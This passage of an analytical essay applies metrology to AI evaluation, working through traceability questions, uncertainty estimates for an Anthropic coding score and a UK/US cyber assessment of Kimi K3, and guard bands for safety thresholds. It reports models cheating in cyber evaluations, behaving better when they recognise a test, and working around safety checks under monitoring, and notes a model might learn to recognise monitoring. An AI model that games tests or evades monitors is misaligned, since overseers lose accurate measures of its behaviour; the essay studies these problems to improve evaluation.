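These objections are convincing against standards that name a benchmark or set a pass mark, but much weaker against rules for reporting. The Canadian institute itself wants nearly all evaluations to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. A rule requiring evaluators to state the interval, identify the model version and keep the logs would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now. However, the network's members have yet to agree on how flexible a report template should be.

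A committee could separate the lasting rules from those that will soon go out of date. The main text would say how to define a measurand, draw up an uncertainty budget and compare results between laboratories. A dated annex would name the current tests, judge models and reference models, and would expire unless renewed. The kilogram is handled similarly, with a permanent definition and a consensus value that CCM has revised three times since 2019. However, ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, and the difficulty band of the Taiwanese benchmark matched the strongest models for about six weeks. A laboratory that constantly tests new models would therefore have to maintain the annex, with authority to change it between committee meetings.

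## Checking a claim that an AI score is traceable

Few published AI scores come from an accredited laboratory, so readers usually have to judge a score from what its publisher has written about it. The formal requirements for traceability come down to six questions:

1. What quantity did the evaluator measure? The answer should name the exact model, test version, software, settings and scoring rule.
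2. Against what reference? Something decides which answers count as right, and somebody should have checked it.
3. Through which documented steps did the evaluator get from the model's raw output to the published number? These include any exclusions and corrections.
4. With what uncertainty, and which sources of error does it cover?
5. Who has confirmed the result by running the test themselves?
6. Until when is it valid?

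The order of the questions matters, because a quantity has to be defined before anyone can state its uncertainty. The cook's measurement of 503 g of flour does well on the first four questions but fails the fifth, because the only other people who have weighed the same flour are neighbours with uncalibrated scales.

### A coding score from Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This test has 66 tasks in which a model uses a computer's command line to work on problems such as physics simulations and formal proofs.

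| Question | Supplied | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Final version of the model, test version, software (Claude Code in its "bare" mode), maximum effort, default sampling | Version of Claude Code, time limits |
| Reference | None | How success is decided, and how often that verdict is wrong |
| Steps | 15 attempts per task, averaged | Results for each task |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | How Anthropic calculated it |
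| Confirmation | Public leaderboard scores for two older models | An outside score for Fable 5.1 |
| Validity | Date and model version | When to repeat the test |

The first row matters because Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic admits that Fable's safeguards block some harmless requests, which may explain the gap. A reader who remembers only that "Claude 5.1" scored 61% has the wrong measurand for Fable, the product most people can buy.

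The standard error has a problem. Fable 5.1 made 990 attempts, and the formula for independent attempts gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{990}} = 1.6\ \text{points}$$

The formula gives 1.9 for the 660 attempts by Mythos 5.1. Both values match Anthropic's range, so Anthropic probably used this formula or a similar one. But 15 attempts at one task are not independent, so the interval is too narrow for claims about new tasks, as with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems.

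For its next test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points from a similar number of tasks and attempts, and attributes most of that to differences between tasks. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 differ as much, Fable 5.1's score has an expanded uncertainty of about 8 points, rather than 3, as a measure of this kind of work. All 66 tasks could instead be about equally hard, but that seems unlikely for such a varied set. Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by only 3.5 points, and a task-by-task comparison could show whether that lead is real.

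Anthropic's confirmation is better than most. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 52.3%, against 51.8% on the public leaderboard, and Fable 5 at 42.0%, against 44.5%. These two older models act as reference models, and on them Anthropic's set-up agrees with the leaderboard's to within about 3 points. The comparison would not reveal an error common to both set-ups, and they could share one because both used Claude Code.

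The answer about the reference is the weakest. Anthropic did check the references for other tests in the same card, and it found faults. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. The original program should pass every check, so running it through the harness tests the harness, much as a brass weight tests a scale. The original passed fewer than 90% of the checks on 34 of the 200 tasks, and Anthropic dropped those tasks. For a physics test called CritPt, experts had to correct 31 of the 71 problem statements. On DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic found that hidden tests had failed valid solutions. Given faults like these in other tests, 55.8% is better described as a well-documented indication than as a traceable result.

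### The assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the UK and US institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The other test uses a mock company network, where an attack takes 32 steps from entry to full control.

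| Question | Supplied | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 41 ExploitBench tasks; the practice network, with a limit of 100 million tokens | The formula for the ExploitBench score |
| Reference | GLM-5.2, a named open model, tested on both | Names of the leading US models; any check on the scoring |
| Steps | Ten attempts on the network; safeguards switched off for the US models | Prompts and scaffold |
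| Uncertainty | 95% intervals on the charts | What the intervals cover; any figure for the step counts |
| Confirmation | Two institutes signed the assessment | Separate results from each |
| Validity | The label "preliminary", with dates of release and update | What the update of 12 August changed |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but completed a full attack on none of the 41 tasks, so the score must give credit for partial progress. On one chart in the assessment, the score is labelled a "success rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that about one attack in three worked.

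The main conclusion is still sound. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports exact scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the average of the leading US models. Without the scoring formula, nobody can calculate the uncertainties exactly, but there is an upper limit. If the tasks are independent and each earns between 0 and 1, the standard uncertainty of an average score $p$ on $n$ tasks can't exceed

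$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives at most 7.3 points for Kimi K3 and 6.7 for the US average, or 9.9 for the difference between them. The actual difference is 44 points, more than four times that limit. The same limit applies to the comparison with GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, only 8 points below Kimi K3. On ExploitBench alone, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 could therefore be chance, although Kimi K3 also reached step 17 on average on the practice network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

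That average includes one attempt in which Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about 15. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. The most capable closed models finished all the steps in six or seven attempts out of ten. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as one success against six about 6% of the time.

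The two institutes tested the US models with safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. The comparison of capability is therefore fair, but it doesn't measure what a member of the public could get each model to do.

On 21 July, the UK's AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't mention checking for cheating. AISI has also shown that raising the compute limit changes a model's measured capability, so the "step 17" result applies only to Kimi K3 with a limit of 100 million tokens.

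TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later released the weights, so other laboratories can now run the same model on their own computers and check the result. AISI had planned to retest the model once the weights were out, on the same basis as other open models.

Neither report supports a claim of traceability, and neither publisher makes one. Anthropic documents its score better, but the institutes' main conclusion is safer. A fault that moved a score by six points would leave most of the institutes' 44-point gap in place, but could eliminate the 3.5-point lead in Anthropic's report.

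### Can a traceable score measure the wrong thing?

A score could pass all six questions and still be useless. In a 2025 position paper, Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science, because concepts such as "reasoning" or "fairness" are as contested as "democracy". They separate four levels: the loose concept people have in mind, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the measurements. AI evaluators tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, and people then argue about the test when they disagree about the concept. On this view, evaluators should settle the definition before building chains of calibration.

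*Reality Check*, a 2025 paper by Reva Schwartz and colleagues, argues that tests of a model's outputs can capture only immediate effects, such as whether an answer is accurate. Such tests miss the effects of people relying on the answers for months, such as workers losing a skill. Measuring those longer-term effects requires studies of people using AI in real settings.

Anthropic's results on FrontierCode, another coding test, show the difficulty on a small scale. As Fable 5.1 puts more effort into each task, its code passes more of the checks for correctness, but above medium effort its overall score falls. The test fails any change outside the scope of the task, even a helpful one, and the model makes more such changes at high effort. That rule suits a project maintainer who wants to accept the code without editing it, but not somebody who just wants working software. Better calibration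 can't settle which of them is right, just as it couldn't fix the target specification bias in the pneumonia data.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make traceability a luxury for later. To find out whether a test is valid, researchers usually compare scores with some outcome that matters, and noisy scores weaken the comparison. Psychologists have a formula for this:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}}\,R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

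Here $r$ is a correlation and each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences. Suppose a coding test truly correlates at 0.8 with how useful models are to a company. If differences between laboratories' harnesses add enough scatter to lower the test's reliability to 0.5, and the reliability of the usefulness ratings is 0.8, the observed correlation is only 0.51. The company might drop a good test because of noisy measurements. Whoever chooses the measurand has to consider validity first, but after that, work on validity and work on measurement depend on each other.

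Elija Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a layered account that separates what evaluators observe directly from what they infer. Time and tokens would count as observed, and reasoning ability as inferred. The paper also asks evaluators to state how a "capability" depends on the operations and scales they chose. This would make it harder to move from a pass rate to a claim about reasoning without justifying the step. But the paper only outlines a programme, and the hardest part, the theory linking the layers, has yet to be written.

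### Models that prepare for the test

AI developers train models towards the kinds of tasks that appear in tests, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Neither problem arises when a brass weight is put on a balance. This difference is a deeper problem for the comparison with metrology than a missing uncertainty estimate.

Training towards a test may improve the underlying skill, raise only the score, or do some of both, and even careful developers can't always tell which has happened. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on maths problems from June 2026 papers, it warned that the training data might include some of those papers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it had another model review every transcript from runs with web access for signs of looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Any cases the reviewer missed could still raise the score.

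When a model can recognise tests, the error is harder to handle, because it biases all the results in the same direction. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of tests but never mistakes real use for one. An evaluator will measure good behaviour about 97% of the time, but users will get it 90% of the time. Neither more runs nor a second laboratory using the same tests will reveal the difference.

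Evaluators can set aside the cases where the model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the evaluation. But if the model mentions this only half the time, the remaining cases still give 96%. Since a correction on 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read together with the findings on models' awareness of evaluation.

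A similar case occurred in physical testing. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. The laboratories' gas analysers worked properly, so their readings could be traceable and still be a poor guide to emissions on the road, which reached up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting portable analysers to cars and driving them. Europe later added road tests to its approval procedure.

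The nearest AI equivalent to a road test is measuring behaviour in actual use. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This avoids artificial tests, but the figure includes only what the monitoring caught, and a model might learn to recognise monitoring. Carmakers that cheated emissions tests did so deliberately, and a regulator could inspect the software once it knew where to look. A language model might behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, and nobody can yet detect this confidently from the weights. Metrology has good methods for measuring objects that don't respond to being measured. For those that do, it can supply calibrated instruments but not a test of behaviour in actual use.

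### Models change faster than standards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card with the 55.8% score. A key comparison between national metrology institutes usually takes years, so customers would have moved to another model before a committee agreed on how to measure the first.

AI models change between versions, and hospitals face a similar problem with blood, which changes within hours. Hospitals can still measure it because their reagents and reference materials stay stable while the patients change. A dated result remains true of the sample it describes. In the same way, Fable 5.1's score still applies to Fable 5.1, but a score for Fable 5.2 requires a new test.

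AI evaluators lack a stable reference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't rank any model above Astra. It could still separate leading models at the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, six weeks before OpenAI published Astra's system card. The models used as judges can also become unavailable. DRACO, a test of long research reports, had Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge, and that model is no longer available. Anthropic used one of its own models instead and warned readers not to compare the scores directly with the original ones, because a change of judge can shift them by 10 to 25 points. In DRACO's own trials, changing the judge altered the scores but kept the models in the same order.

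Michael Saxon and colleagues anticipated much of this in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, a 2024 paper that called for a discipline of "model metrology". They argued that scores on fixed benchmarks inevitably reach the maximum without showing how a system will do in use. They wanted specialists, separate from the people who build models, to develop tools that generate fresh tests for particular settings. Fresh tests work well against memorised questions and scores stuck at 100%, but they make the stability problem worse. Each new batch is in effect a new instrument, and evaluators would have to link it to the previous one by testing the same frozen reference models on both.

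### Smaller safety margins

The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that AI safety researchers from several countries published in May 2025, treats metrology as part of assessing AI risk. It argues that more precise measurement would allow smaller safety margins, which is a practical reason to do all this work.

Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model whose true score on a test of dangerous skills is above 60%. A laboratory with an expanded uncertainty of 15 points can clear a model only if the measured score is 45% or less. A second laboratory, with an uncertainty of 5 points, can clear a model that measures up to 55%. Engineers call the gap between the limit and the highest passing measurement a guard band, and use it when they decide whether a machined part is within tolerance. The same model, with a true score of 50%, would usually fail at the first laboratory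 and pass at the second.

That gives developers a commercial reason to pay for good measurement, which most arguments for AI metrology don't offer. But the smaller margin is only justified if the 5 points include the errors that matter. If the laboratory stopped its runs at a token limit that a determined attacker would exceed, and the extra computing would add 12 points, a model measured at 55% is above the threshold. Halving the statistical error without changing the token limit would make the rule more dangerous by narrowing the guard band.
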